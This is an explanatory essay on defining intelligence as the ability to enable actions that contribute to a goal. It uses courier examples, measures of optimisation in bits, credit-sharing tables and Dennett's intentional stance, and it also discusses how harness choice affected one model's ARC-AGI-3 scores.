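# Intelligence as the ability to enable actions that contribute to a goal

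## What does it mean to define intelligence by actions that contribute to a goal?

Intelligence is the general name for whatever lets people, animals and perhaps machines solve problems, learn and act sensibly. Psychologists have tested for it since 1905, when Alfred Binet devised the first modern intelligence test, but have never agreed on what it is. *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) lists 71 definitions from dictionaries, psychologists and researchers in artificial intelligence (AI). Some equate intelligence with judgement, some with abstract thinking, and one with whatever intelligence tests measure.

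Many definitions of intelligence are goal-based, meaning that they treat intelligence as an ability to bring about or enable actions that contribute to a goal. The most general version defines intelligence as the ability to enable actions that contribute to a goal. This wording has no known author and matches none of the 71 definitions exactly, but many definitions closely resemble it, most of them from AI. The word "goal" occurs in nine of the 18 definitions from AI researchers, in two of the 35 from psychologists and in none of the 18 from dictionaries and organisations.

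### Four couriers

A courier has to deliver a parcel from a depot on one side of a town to an address on the other by noon. A river with several bridges runs through the town. Four couriers might take the job.

- The route courier has memorised one route and follows it turn by turn.
- The map courier has a map, knows the destination and works out a way there.
- The slow courier has the same map and knows the same destination, but needs many minutes for a choice that takes the map courier a few seconds.
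- The rulebook courier carries a thick book in which somebody else has written down what to do in every case, and reads off each turn without needing to know where the parcel is going.

The goal here is a state of affairs in which the parcel is at the address by noon. A goal can also be a ranking of states. For example, a dry parcel at eleven is better than a wet one at five to twelve, which is better than no parcel. In both cases, the goal is a standard for judging actions as better or worse. The environment is the situation the courier acts in, including the streets, the traffic, what the courier can see while riding, and what the sender will accept as a delivery.

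On a quiet morning with plenty of time, all four couriers succeed.

### The wording

An ability can go unused. The map courier asleep at the depot still has the ability to find a way across town. In Genetics and Human Agency's *David Wechsler on cognitive capacity*, Turkheimer quotes from a 1935 chapter by the psychologist David Wechsler on the related word "capacity". One of Wechsler's examples was vital capacity, the greatest volume of air that a person can take into the lungs, which doesn't shrink while they breathe quietly.

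Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, saw a difficulty in this. In *Structure of Intelligence* (1993), he wrote that nobody can measure intelligence that its owner never uses, and he doubted that anyone could study it even in theory. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Legg and Hutter allow that an agent with no objective might be intelligent in an abstract sense, but add that its intelligence would be unobservable and of no practical consequence. Both points concern evidence, and they are a good reason not to credit intelligence to something that has never done anything, but the sleeping courier delivered parcels all last week.

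It matters whether intelligence is defined as an ability or as a record of success. A contributor to the online discussion *Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals* gives the example of a child who works through Raven's Progressive Matrices, a test of completing visual patterns, without any particular interest. The child may be able to solve every item and still do badly. The low score is misleading if intelligence is the ability, but correct if intelligence is the success an agent actually achieves, which is what Legg and Hutter's formal measure adds up.

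"Enable" is broader than "perform". A delivery may depend on a dispatcher who works out the route and phones it through to the courier, even though the dispatcher never moves the parcel. Molina (2026), in *What Is an Intelligent System?*, describes engineered systems as able to change their surroundings themselves or recommend to their users how to change them. Enabling also includes creating options. A courier who borrows the key to the park gate before setting out is no closer to the address, but has one more way to get there. The forum post *measuring intelligence and reverse engineering goals* bases a measure of intelligence on this idea. It defines an agent as intelligent to the extent that it tends to achieve "convergent instrumental goals", which are intermediate goals that help with almost any further goal.

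The word "enable" is too broad on its own, since a bicycle enables a delivery and so does a bridge. Unless the definition is restricted to thinking or computation, it describes competence, which includes everything that lets a system reach its goals: body, tools, money and knowledge as well as intelligence. Chen, in *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026), also observes that authors rarely explain how intelligence enables intelligent behaviour. Saying that a system can adapt to its environment, for example, does not explain how it chooses its next move in chess. This criticism is fair, and goal-based definitions do not answer it. Legg and Hutter leave the question open on purpose. They regard intelligence as the effect of capacities such as reasoning and planning, but they do not list these capacities because the list would depend on the task and because machines might have some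 that humans lack.

"Contribute" makes room for partial success and for bad luck. An action's contribution is the amount by which it raises the chance or the degree of reaching the goal, compared with a stated alternative. Suppose that a courier who takes the old bridge has a 60 per cent chance of arriving by noon and one who takes the new bridge has a 90 per cent chance. The contribution of choosing the new bridge over the old one is then

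P(on time | new bridge) − P(on time | old bridge) = 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3.

The contribution is 0.3 even if a burst tyre makes the parcel late. Compared with a third way across that offers a 95 per cent chance of success, the same choice has a contribution of −0.05, so one has to state the alternative. Where success comes in degrees, an expected score replaces the probability. Molina's example is a self-driving car choosing a route. One can measure the success of that choice by travel time, safety, comfort, fuel and tolls.

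These chances must be based on the information available when the courier chooses, or every unlucky choice would count as stupid. They also depend on the context of the task. In *Living Together* (2017), Neil Lawrence imagines someone fetching a ball from a known spot, then asks what changes if the ball has landed in an angry neighbour's garden. Walking straight up to it may no longer be clever. Lawrence treats intelligence as primarily a property of actions, given a goal and a context, and uses "an intelligence" only secondarily for the entity that performs them. Defining intelligence as an "ability" instead starts from the system and judges its actions as products of that ability.

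The definition doesn't specify whose goal counts. The sender wants the parcel to arrive, while the courier may mainly want the fee. Authors who define intelligence this way disagree about whose goal matters. In a 2003 interview that Legg and Hutter reprint in part, the psychologist Robert Sternberg defined intelligence as skill in achieving whatever you yourself want to attain in life. *The Essence of Intelligence* (Poole and Mackworth, 2026) lists goals and preferences among an agent's inputs, along with its prior knowledge and observations. A judgment of a courier's intelligence therefore has to specify the goal, because the same person can be excellent at collecting fees and terrible at arriving by noon.

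### From Wechsler to Legg and Hutter

Wechsler's definition is the oldest of the main goal-based ones. He described intelligence as a person's global capacity "to act purposefully, to think rationally, and to deal effectively with his environment", in the wording of Pearson's *David Wechsler, PhD*. Sources date the definition differently depending on the edition they cite. A psychology textbook from Macmillan gives 1944 and 1977, and Lancaster University's *Intelligence* gives 1958. *The Bellevue Intelligence Tests (Wechsler, 1939)* (2012), a Spanish history of his first test, traces the idea of a global capacity to 1939, and the front matter of Wechsler's *The Measurement of Adult Intelligence* (1944) dates the first edition to April 1939. The definition requires rational thought as well as purposeful action and effective dealing with the environment, and Wechsler held that personality and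 other "non-intellective" factors also help to form intelligence.

In *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (1976), Newell and Simon dropped the requirements that an intelligent system be a person and that it think rationally. They wrote that computer scientists measure a system's intelligence by its "ability to achieve stated ends in the face of variations, difficulties and complexities" in the task environment. Their main addition was the mention of variations. They argued that tasks of limited scope hide the need for intelligence because a programmer can foresee everything that might happen. Their better-known claim, that only systems that manipulate symbols can be generally intelligent, is a separate empirical hypothesis. They are less consistent about whose goal counts. The ends are "stated" in one passage, presumably by a user, but a few pages later general intelligent action is behaviour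 appropriate to the ends "of the system".

In *Outline for a Theory of Intelligence* (1991), the American robotics engineer James Albus defined intelligence as the ability to act appropriately in an uncertain environment. Appropriate action increases the probability of success, and success means achieving subgoals that support an ultimate goal. Albus thus added probability to the definition, and with it the idea of contribution, though he did not specify the baseline for that increase. He dropped learning as a requirement, so a creature that acts well on instinct is intelligent, and learning makes it more so. His scale of intelligence therefore runs from a thermostat to the most sophisticated computer anyone could build. The ultimate goal and the criteria of success both come from outside the system. Designers and operators set them for machines, and for living things the ultimate goal is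 to propagate genes. The biological goal is awkward because, as Legg and Hutter remark about tests on animals, bacteria might be the most intelligent life on earth if survival or number of offspring measured success.

John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, gave the shortest definition. In *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, a question-and-answer page of which an earlier version dates from 2004, McCarthy (2007) calls intelligence "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". The word "computational" excludes the bicycle, which the earlier definitions did not. The definition omits Albus's uncertainty and subgoals, and it isn't tied to a kind of creature. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of John McCarthy* (2012), he links intelligence to the ability to do certain things, whether a human, a Martian or a mechanism does them. Asked on the 2007 page for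 a solid definition that makes no reference to human intelligence, he answered that there was none yet, because nobody could say in general which computational procedures deserve to be called intelligent. His definition therefore limits intelligence to computation without specifying which computations count.

Legg and Hutter derived their version from ten psychologists' definitions, from which they extracted three common features: an individual interacts with an environment, the individual can succeed or profit there, and the environment contains situations that nobody could fully anticipate. Their definition is "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of ..." They stated it in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* (2006) and set out the derivation at length the following year. Of the ten definitions, only Sternberg's mentions goals and only Wechsler's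 mentions acting purposefully, while most of the others mention learning, adjusting, adapting or solving problems. Legg and Hutter added the goal themselves, reasoning that success implies some objective. This is a reasonable reading, but a psychologist who thinks of adaptation as something that happens to an organism without any goal need not accept it.

Their main addition is the wide range of environments, although David Fogel had already written in 1995 of meeting goals "in a range of environments". They also dropped McCarthy's restriction to computation. In their formal model, the agent sends actions to the environment and receives observations and a reward, a number that indicates how good its situation is. In their example, a player guesses in each round how many of two tossed 50-cent coins will land heads, and keeps both coins if the guess is right. The guess is the action, the fallen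 coins are the observation, and the dollar is the reward. In a narrow sense the agent always has the same goal, to collect as much reward as possible, but in a broader sense the environment sets the goal by determining what earns the reward.

Later writers have continued to adjust the definition. The online essay *Playing Taboo with “Intelligence”* divides an agent's ability to achieve goals by the resources it uses. The essay calls the result "efficient cross-domain optimization" and presents it as a stipulated definition that readers may accept or reject.

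### Four factors, and two that are easy to confuse

Goal awareness, processing speed, flexibility and robustness might each make one system more intelligent than another, and older definitions in Legg and Hutter's collection already point to all four. In *A Dictionary of Psychology* (1952), James Drever attributes at least minimal intelligence to people and animals that are even dimly aware that their actions bear on an objective. Ray Kurzweil (2000) requires the optimal use of limited resources, including time, and under a time limit it matters how many mental steps a system completes per second. David Poole and his co-authors (1998) require an intelligent agent to be flexible to changing goals and environments. Legg and Hutter's own definition covers robustness by including a wide range of environments. They find Drever's definition very similar to their own, but they restate his clause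 as an ability to choose actions so as to achieve an objective, omitting awareness without discussion.

Flexibility and robustness often go together, so writers easily confuse them. Flexibility is the ability to change the means, or to take up a new goal, when circumstances change. The map courier shows flexibility by taking another street when a bridge closes, or by turning round when the sender rings to redirect the parcel to the hospital. Robustness is the degree to which success persists across different situations, whether or not the behaviour changes. In a vehicle that can handle any road surface, the route courier can make the same turns every day and arrive despite mud, ice or cobbles, but the vehicle doesn't help when the destination changes.

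Neither flexibility nor robustness guarantees the other. A courier who changes course at every rumour of a traffic jam is flexible but may deliver fewer parcels than one who never changes course. Legg and Hutter's survey lists an agent's ability to adapt to different objectives and environments, which is flexibility, as a common feature of definitions of intelligence. The definition they draw from the survey mentions only achieving goals across environments, which is robustness. They regard learning and adapting as implicit, because these capacities enable an agent to succeed in many environments. Adapting does help an agent succeed widely, but wide success is evidence of adapting only if nothing else explains it, and the vehicle explains the route courier's success.

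The rulebook courier is harder to classify. When the bridge closes, the courier consults the page on closed bridges and takes another street, as the map courier does. The courier's behaviour changes with the circumstances and the parcel arrives by noon, but the person who wrote that page had worked out the detour long before.

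## How much of a success is due to intelligence?

If a courier gets around a closed bridge by following a rulebook, whoever wrote the rulebook deserves some of the credit. Most successes depend on several things, such as thinking, equipment, money, other people and luck. A goal-based definition of intelligence therefore needs a way to separate the contribution of thinking from the rest.

### Luck

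In the abstract of his 1991 paper, Albus calls intelligence "that which produces successful behavior". This short definition is too broad, because a lucky guess also produces successful behaviour. His longer wording excludes luck by requiring that an appropriate action raise the probability of success. For example, a courier who picks every turn at random might still deliver a parcel by noon about one morning in twenty, but choosing turns this way makes success no likelier than chance.

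One punctual delivery is weak evidence of a courier's ability. Suppose that a courier on foot who plans the route has a 20 per cent chance of arriving by noon, and one who walks at random has a 5 per cent chance. A punctual arrival is then only four times as likely from the planner. If the chances on different mornings are independent, three punctual arrivals in a row are 64 times as likely from the planner (0.008 against 0.000125).

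### Measuring success in bits

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI, proposed a scale for how small a target a system has hit in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). The scale requires a ranking of the possible outcomes from best to worst and a way of measuring how many there are. One counts the outcomes that are at least as good as the one achieved, divides by the number of all possible outcomes, and takes the base-2 logarithm of the reciprocal:

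optimisation in bits = log₂(all possible outcomes ÷ outcomes at least as good as the one achieved).

Suppose there are 1,024 equally likely outcomes and a system lands in the best four. Since 1,024 ÷ 4 = 256, which is 2⁸, the result is worth 8 bits. Each halving of the target adds one bit, so landing in the best two would be worth 9 bits and hitting the single best outcome would be worth 10. The forum post *How to measure optimisation power* gives 19.9 bits for a one-in-a-million result, and also says that nobody has specified exactly what a million random tries would be.

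That complaint matters because the figure depends on what would have happened otherwise. The later post *Towards Measures of Optimisation* uses a default distribution, which gives the probability of each outcome if the agent did nothing or took some standard action. If one of the four best outcomes would have happened half the time anyway, reaching one of them counts as 1 bit instead of 8. People also apply defaults without noticing. Yudkowsky remarks that humans have little admiration for another human's solution if it seems obvious to them, even if a chimpanzee or a snail would hardly ever find it.

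The scale applies to outcomes, so luck can raise the score. The random walker who happens to arrive by noon scores log₂(1 ÷ 0.05), or about 4.3 bits. When the odds are known, Yudkowsky suggests scoring the plan instead, by how few of all possible plans have an expected value at least as high. He also treats a high score as evidence that something was steering towards the outcome. But, as a comment on his post points out, if every optimiser one might meet achieves at least 100 bits, an outcome worth 10 bits is evidence against an optimiser, even though only one random outcome in 1,024 would be as good. One has to compare how likely the outcome is with an optimiser and without one, as with the planner and the random walker.

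Bits don't measure difficulty either. A reader of Yudkowsky's follow-up post, *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008), compared a program that must print ten million identical binary digits with one that must print ten million digits encoding a pleasant song. Only two strings meet the first requirement, so success counts as 9,999,999 bits. Far more strings meet the second, so success counts as fewer bits, although writing a song is surely harder than repeating a digit. Yudkowsky replied that the repeated digit looks easy because a person immediately thinks of a short program that prints it. Somebody who could only submit random strings to a tester, and hear "good" or "bad", would find the song easier. This is correct, but it means that difficulty depends on who is searching and how, which counting outcomes doesn't capture.

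### What "efficient" adds

Yudkowsky defines intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization" rather than equating it with bits. "Cross-domain" refers to success in many kinds of situation, and "efficient" refers to using few resources. Natural selection took billions of years and an enormous number of trials to produce eyes and wings. Yudkowsky argues that human engineers with 3.85 billion years and 10⁴⁴ experiments would have produced far better designs, so a measure of intelligence should not rate natural selection as their equal. Similarly, in *Living Together*, Lawrence considers one agent more intelligent than another with the same goal and information if it reaches the goal using less of some resource, such as energy.

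Efficiency is hard to quantify. Yudkowsky first suggested dividing the bits by the resources used. The economist Robin Hanson objected that this makes little sense and recommended a production function, which describes a system's output on a task as a function of its inputs and features. One can then work out how much the output changes when one input changes and the rest stay the same.

In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, Yudkowsky accepts that dividing the bits achieved by the resources used is a crude measure. If one mind achieves 40 bits with a trillion arithmetic operations and another achieves 80 bits with two trillion, the ratio is the same for both. Yet an 80-bit outcome is about a trillion times rarer than a 40-bit one, and he suspects that the mind that achieves it is better designed. A plain ratio would also favour simple devices. A thermostat achieves its few bits with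 almost no energy, so it might score higher than an engineer.

Yudkowsky was not satisfied with production functions either. Many of a mind's inputs and outputs, such as memories and essays, have no common unit, and using market prices leaves the valuation to traders, who may be foolish. He concluded that he might have to settle for a ranking, in which one system is more intelligent than another if it does better with the same resources. One can often make this comparison, but the ranking is incomplete because one system may do better when resources are scarce and the other when they are plentiful.

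### The money and legs objections

Legg and Hutter informally define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, which seems to confuse intelligence with power. Somebody who inherits a billion dollars can achieve far more goals than before, in almost any country or line of work, and somebody who loses both legs can achieve fewer, but neither has become more or less intelligent.

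A reader of *Measuring Optimization Power* made a similar point about Yudkowsky's measure of optimization in bits, noting that wealth and power also help people achieve unlikely goals. Another reader replied that wealth is a way of outsourcing intelligence, because a person can buy a phone that smart engineers designed instead of designing one. This is true of much that money buys, but the intelligence that went into the phone's design is still the engineers' rather than the buyer's.

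Legg and Hutter's formal model handles this question better because the agent only chooses actions, while its body and bank balance belong to the environment. Comparing two agents means putting them in the same set of environments, with the same bodies and balances, so neither can score higher just by being richer. This works well for algorithms but less well for people, whose strength and charm seem to belong to them as much as their reasoning does. Anyone who applies the model to a person has to decide which parts of that person count as the agent and which as the environment.

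McCarthy's phrase "the computational part" excludes both wealth and physical ability. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, instead limits the definition to cognitive tasks, because a naive reader of Legg and Hutter might conclude that a stronger agent is more intelligent. His restriction rules out physical ability but doesn't fully rule out wealth, since a rich person can do well on a cognitive task by hiring a mathematician. McCarthy's restriction excludes the money spent on the mathematician, because it applies to the means of success rather than the task. It doesn't settle whether the mathematician, or a computer that the rich person buys, counts as part of the system.

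Another reply is to distinguish competence from intelligence. Losing one's legs reduces competence but not intelligence. The distinction makes it easier to ask what would happen if only one factor changed, for example if a system processed information twice as fast but had the same body and knowledge. It also discourages some hasty inferences. A company can do things that none of its employees could do alone, but this doesn't prove that it is more intelligent than they are, because it also has thousands of hands and many offices.

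Calling an agent competent leaves open which parts of its competence count as intelligence. One suggestion is that intelligence helps an agent choose, develop and carry out plans, while resources such as money mainly help with carrying them out. If someone has a plan that will defeat its own purpose, a billion dollars will probably help them complete it sooner, whereas better thinking may lead them to drop it. This distinction is rough, because knowing the street names also helps a courier plan, and most people would call that knowledge rather than intelligence.

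### Dividing the credit

Even with a clear line between intelligence and everything else, it may be impossible to say how much each contributed to a success. Suppose a courier can travel on foot or by van, and can pick turns at random or plan the route. The chances of arriving by noon are as follows.

| | At random | With a plan |
|---|---|---|
| On foot | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| By van | 0.40 | 0.90 |

Planning the route raises the chance of success by 0.15 on foot and by 0.50 in the van. Using the van instead of walking raises it by 0.35 with random turns and by 0.70 with a planned route. Planning and the van together raise it from 0.05 to 0.90, a gain of 0.85.

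If the courier starts on foot with no plan, then makes a plan and then gets the van, planning seems to have contributed 0.15 and the van 0.70. If the van comes before the plan, the van seems to have contributed 0.35 and planning 0.50. Both accounts add up to 0.85. One can also average over the two orders:

planning: (0.15 + 0.50) ÷ 2 = 0.325

van: (0.35 + 0.70) ÷ 2 = 0.525.

This method credits planning with about 38 per cent of the gain. Game theorists call the average the Shapley value. It is the only rule that divides up the whole gain, gives interchangeable factors equal shares, gives nothing to a factor that never makes a difference, and gives consistent results when several tasks are added together.

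Those conditions are attractive, but the facts of the example don't require them. Planning alone would have added 0.15 and the van alone 0.35, and having both would have added a further 0.35. The average splits this joint gain equally between them. A haulage firm that already owns the van has good reason to credit all of the joint gain to planning, because it wants to know what a planner would add to its existing fleet.

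Where planning helps most also depends on whether we measure its effect as a difference or a ratio. Planning adds more to the chance of success in the van (0.50, compared with 0.15 on foot), but it multiplies the chance by more on foot (4, compared with 2.25 in the van). Bits are logarithms of ratios, so someone who thinks in bits and someone who thinks in percentage points can agree on all four chances and still disagree about where planning matters most.

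The table is a small production function of the kind Hanson recommended, and it is more informative than any single division of the credit. It also shows that the planner does better than the random walker with either form of transport. Establishing that one courier is more intelligent than another requires comparing them with the same vehicle and the same information, but it doesn't require calculating how much of one delivery was due to intelligence.

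### One AI model with two scores

The same difficulty arises in testing AI. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar, game-like environments whose rules the player has to work out. A model takes the test through a harness, the software that passes information to it and controls what it can carry over from earlier steps. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, published two scores for OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the standard harness and 99.9 per cent with a harness that uses OpenAI's own way of managing context, the material available to the model at each step.

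With the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it selects. The other harness, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, also preserves the model's internal reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work. The higher-scoring run also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* argues that the harness produced the higher score. Its best evidence is a run with the Provider Adapter in which the testers set Astra's reasoning effort to "none". Astra still scored 96.7 per cent, 34 points more than with the standard harness at maximum effort. This is good evidence that the harness mattered more than the effort setting, but not that it mattered more than the model, because every run used the same model and the harness needs a model to choose its moves.

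Both scores depend on the harness as well as the model. The standard score is better for comparing models from different companies, because they can all be tested under the same conditions. TNW points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with 7.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model tested with the standard harness. That is like comparing a planner in a van with a random walker on foot and attributing the whole difference to planning.

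The higher score is a better guide to what Astra can do for someone who uses it with OpenAI's own context management, and it may also be a better guide to Astra's ability. If a model can make good use of its earlier reasoning but the harness discards it, the model's score will understate its ability. Identical conditions can therefore disadvantage some models more than others. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a similar effect for GPT-5.6 Sol, which solved all six levels of one game when its harness retained reasoning and condensed long conversations. No leading model on the official leaderboard had solved any level of that game beyond the first.

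McCarthy's definition doesn't determine which of the two scores to use, because managing context is also computation. If Astra and the Provider Adapter count as one system, that system's score is 99.9 per cent. Measuring what Astra adds requires other models' scores with the same harness, which would fill in the missing cells of a table like the courier's.

### People who don't act, and people who only advise

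Intelligent people can also fail because they don't act on what they have worked out. A courier who wants to deliver a parcel on time and has found the best route may still sit in a café until it is too late. Philosophers call this weakness of will. If intelligence were defined as success in reaching one's goals, the courier would count as unintelligent despite having planned well. The word "enable" avoids this result, because the courier's thinking made a punctual delivery possible.

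However, some weakness of will is relevant to intelligence, because predicting one's own behavior is part of planning. Couriers who know that they can't pass a café without stopping should take that into account when they choose a route. A plan that requires willpower the planner lacks is worse because it raises the chance of success by less.

The courier who doesn't care whether the parcel arrives, by contrast, may never have worked out a route. Here, having the ability means that the courier would find a good route if they tried. One can test this by offering a bonus. If the courier starts arriving on time the same day, with no chance to learn anything new, they probably had the ability all along. If the bonus changes nothing, indifference was at most part of the explanation.

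An adviser may also have no stake in the goal. A retired dispatcher might tell the van driver which way to go without caring about the parcel, the sender or the fee. Using the figures above, good advice could raise the driver's chance of success from 0.40 to 0.90, a contribution of 0.50 relative to the sender's goal, whatever the dispatcher wants. If the driver ignores the advice, it contributes nothing, but the dispatcher's ability is unchanged. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, depended on a person to move its pieces. If it had been unable to communicate its moves, observers would have had no evidence of its intelligence, but it could still have been intelligent. A system that formed accurate beliefs but never advised anyone would be harder to classify, which is why some people prefer to define intelligence as accurate belief.

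Good advisers think of new options as well as predicting the results of existing ones. In *On the universal definition of intelligence*, Chen makes proposing actions part of "gainability", the capacity to obtain benefits by using predictions. Gainability also includes judging the value of the resulting states. Chen separates proposing from predicting because someone can predict accurately and still think of very few things to do. He also thinks that a person who proposes many actions but predicts poorly can count as highly intelligent. To show the value of proposals, he gives the example of two students working on a mathematical problem, where the one with ten solutions is more likely to have found the most elegant one.

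A goal-based definition can include this ability without a new term, because a proposal enables an action that nobody would otherwise have considered. A third way across the river may be better than both bridges, but it helps the courier only if somebody thinks of it. A tenth idea that is worse than the first nine does not help with this delivery and takes time to consider, so the number of proposals matters less than Chen suggests.

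Chen allows the benefit to go to someone else, such as the agent's family, which helps his definition cover advisers. But requiring a benefit brings back the problem of money. In another of his examples, two people predict a good olive harvest. One uses less oil until the price falls, while the other reserves the olive presses in advance and makes a fortune renting them out. Chen considers the second person more intelligent, but reserving presses takes money. A neighbour with the same idea but no savings would make nothing from it, and on Chen's definition would seem to be less intelligent for being poor. If intelligence is the ability to enable actions, the neighbour's idea deserves the same credit, because it would enable anyone who could pay the deposit to make the same fortune.

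## When does a system have a goal?

The neighbour with the olive presses wants a fortune and the sender wants a parcel delivered, so it is clear which goals their ideas should serve. A stone in a field has no obvious goal, but if somebody decides that its goal is to lie still, it achieves that goal perfectly. Likewise, if a courier wanders at random and ends up at the gasworks, somebody can decide that the goal was to reach the gasworks by that exact route, and the courier has achieved it.

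According to the triviality objection, whatever a system does achieves some goal. A goal-based definition of intelligence needs an answer to this objection because it rates systems by how well their actions serve a goal. If anyone may choose the goal after watching the behaviour, every system can get the highest rating.

Requiring that actions contribute to a goal excludes the stone but not the courier. An action contributes to a goal only in comparison with an alternative, and the stone has no alternative to lying still. The courier could have turned left instead of right at any corner, so each turn raised the chance of completing that exact route. The definition therefore also needs a way to exclude goals that an observer has made up to fit the behavior.

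### Dennett's answer

In *True Believers*, the American philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981) raised the objection against his own theory. The lectern in his lecture room could be said to believe that it is at the centre of the civilised world and to want above all to stay there. A rational agent with this belief and desire would stay put, as the lectern does. Dennett replied that this description adds no predictive power, because everyone already knew that the lectern would do nothing and chose its beliefs and desires to fit.

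Dennett describes three ways of predicting what a system will do. The first uses its physical make-up and the laws of physics. The second relies on its design, as when people expect an alarm clock to ring at the time they set, without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. The third, the intentional stance, treats the system as a rational agent. An observer works out what the system ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, given its purpose, and then predicts that it will act to get what it wants. On this approach, a system has a goal when an observer can predict its behaviour better, or with less work, by ascribing the goal to it than by describing its mechanism.

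A chess program is a clear case of a system with a goal. Its opponent can't trace its calculations, but can predict that it won't take a knight if doing so would lose a rook. Dennett estimates that perhaps half a dozen of the many legal moves in a typical position have any merit. An opponent who assumes that the program's goal is to win can therefore rule out most moves, even when more than one remains.

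A thermostat is a weaker case. If we assume its goal is to keep the room at 20 degrees, we can predict that it will turn on the boiler when somebody opens a window. But the rule "the switch closes below 20 degrees" gives the same prediction and is just as short. Ascribing a goal therefore saves almost no work for people who know how a thermostat works, though it helps people who don't.

A bacterium that swims towards oxygen falls in between. If we assume its goal is to reach oxygen, we can predict where a population of bacteria will gather, and that they will gather elsewhere if somebody moves the supply. But many species also follow a simple rule. The bacterium swims straight for a while, then tumbles into a random new direction, and it tumbles less often when conditions are improving. This rule predicts the zigzag path of a single bacterium better than the goal does.

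In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett proposes explaining a system's behaviour by a goal only when no single mechanism explains the same behaviour. An animal seeks food in many ways and in response to many different sensations. The goal of getting food covers all of this behaviour and nothing else, and no single chemical explanation does. In a thermostat, one mechanism explains everything that the supposed goal explains, so the goal isn't needed. Dennett still counts the thermostat as a system with beliefs and desires, though a very poor example of one. The dispute may not matter much in practice. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) recommends studying thermostats as if they were agents, even if the sceptics are right that they lack something important.

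### Does it depend on who is looking?

McCarthy's definition of intelligence refers to achieving goals but doesn't specify what it means for a system to achieve one. In *John McCarthy's definition of intelligence*, the computer scientist Richard Sutton (2020) used Dennett's idea to answer this question. For Sutton, a system achieves goals if it is more useful to understand it by the outcomes it tends to produce than by its inner workings. For example, someone who lives with a thermostat can best understand it by the temperature it maintains, while someone repairing it has to think about the mechanism.

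Sutton had made the same proposal on his website in 2016. Matuschak, in *Rich Sutton*, summarises it as the view that whether a system has a goal depends on the relation between the system and its observer. This view has an odd consequence when combined with McCarthy's definition. An engineer looking for a bug in a chess program thinks about its mechanism, so for that engineer the program would have no goal and hence no intelligence, even though it plays as well as ever.

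Dennett rejects this kind of relativity. He writes that people can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but how well it works is an objective fact. He imagines Martians who can predict human behaviour from physics alone. They could predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers and vocal cords as the broker orders 500 shares. But they would miss a real pattern if they didn't see that countless other movements would have placed the same order, with the same effect on the market.

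Sutton's wording can avoid the problem if we specify what we want to explain. The thermostat's goal helps predict next week's room temperature but doesn't help much in explaining why the switch is sticking. The householder and the repairer can agree on both points.

### Measuring the gain in prediction

Suppose an observer watches a stranger make ten two-way choices at street corners, nine of them towards the station. The observer can score a hypothesis about the stranger by adding up the base-2 logarithms of the probabilities it gave to those choices. A perfect prediction scores 0, and worse predictions score below 0. The score is in bits and measures how well the hypothesis predicts behaviour, whereas Yudkowsky's bits measure how rare an outcome is.

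If the stranger chooses at random, each choice has a probability of one half, so the score is

10 × log₂ 0.5 = −10 bits.

If the stranger is heading for the station and makes the right choice 90 per cent of the time, the score is

9 × log₂ 0.9 + log₂ 0.1 ≈ −1.4 − 3.3 = −4.7 bits.

The goal hypothesis gains 5.3 bits, which means that it makes these ten choices about 40 times as likely as chance does.

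However, a made-up goal can score even better. The hypothesis that the stranger wanted to make exactly these ten choices predicts all of them and scores 0. To prevent this, the observer can penalize each hypothesis according to the number of alternatives it was picked from. There are 1,024 possible sequences of ten choices, so the penalty for picking one is 10 bits. If the station was one of eight plausible destinations, the penalty for picking it is 3 bits.

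| Hypothesis | Score for the ten choices | Cost of picking it out | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | −10 | 0 | −10 |
| Heading for the station | −4.7 | −3 | −7.7 |
| Wanting exactly these ten choices | 0 | −10 | −10 |

The made-up goal does no better than chance, while the station remains 2.3 bits ahead of chance. The stone doesn't gain anything either, because it has only one possible action, which chance already predicts with certainty.

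Two papers generalise this comparison. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) describes a system either as a device, which maps inputs to outputs, or as an agent, which optimises some function. It uses Bayes' rule to calculate how probable each description is, given the system's behaviour. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a measure of how well a goal predicts a system's behaviour, called "maximum entropy goal-directedness".

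The main example is a mouse with cheese either to its left or to its right. The calculation starts from a candidate goal, such as getting the cheese, and a causal model of how the mouse's moves affect whether it gets there. For each possible level of success, it finds the most random behaviour that achieves that level. This adds no assumption beyond the goal and the level of success, and it allows for mice that pursue the cheese badly. The score is how much better the best-fitting of these behaviours predicts the real mouse than chance does. A mouse that moves towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time scores 0.19 in natural logarithms, or about 0.28 bits. One that always does so scores 0.69, or 1 bit, the maximum for a single two-way choice.

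The measure gives zero for any goal that the system can't affect. It gives a mouse that always runs away from the cheese the full score, because always avoiding the cheese is no more likely to be an accident than always reaching it. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could give such a mouse a negative score instead. Either way, being goal-directed is different from being intelligent, since a courier may always head for the wrong address.

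The score also depends heavily on which variables the observer measures goals over. Any system that always does the same thing in the same situation is maximally goal-directed towards its own actions, which is the triviality objection again. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by measuring goals over other variables, such as where the mouse ends up, and mention penalties for complicated goals as an alternative. But an observer who leaves out the variable that the system's goal is about may get a misleadingly low score, so a low score is not evidence that the system has no goal.

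### Goals as inner causes

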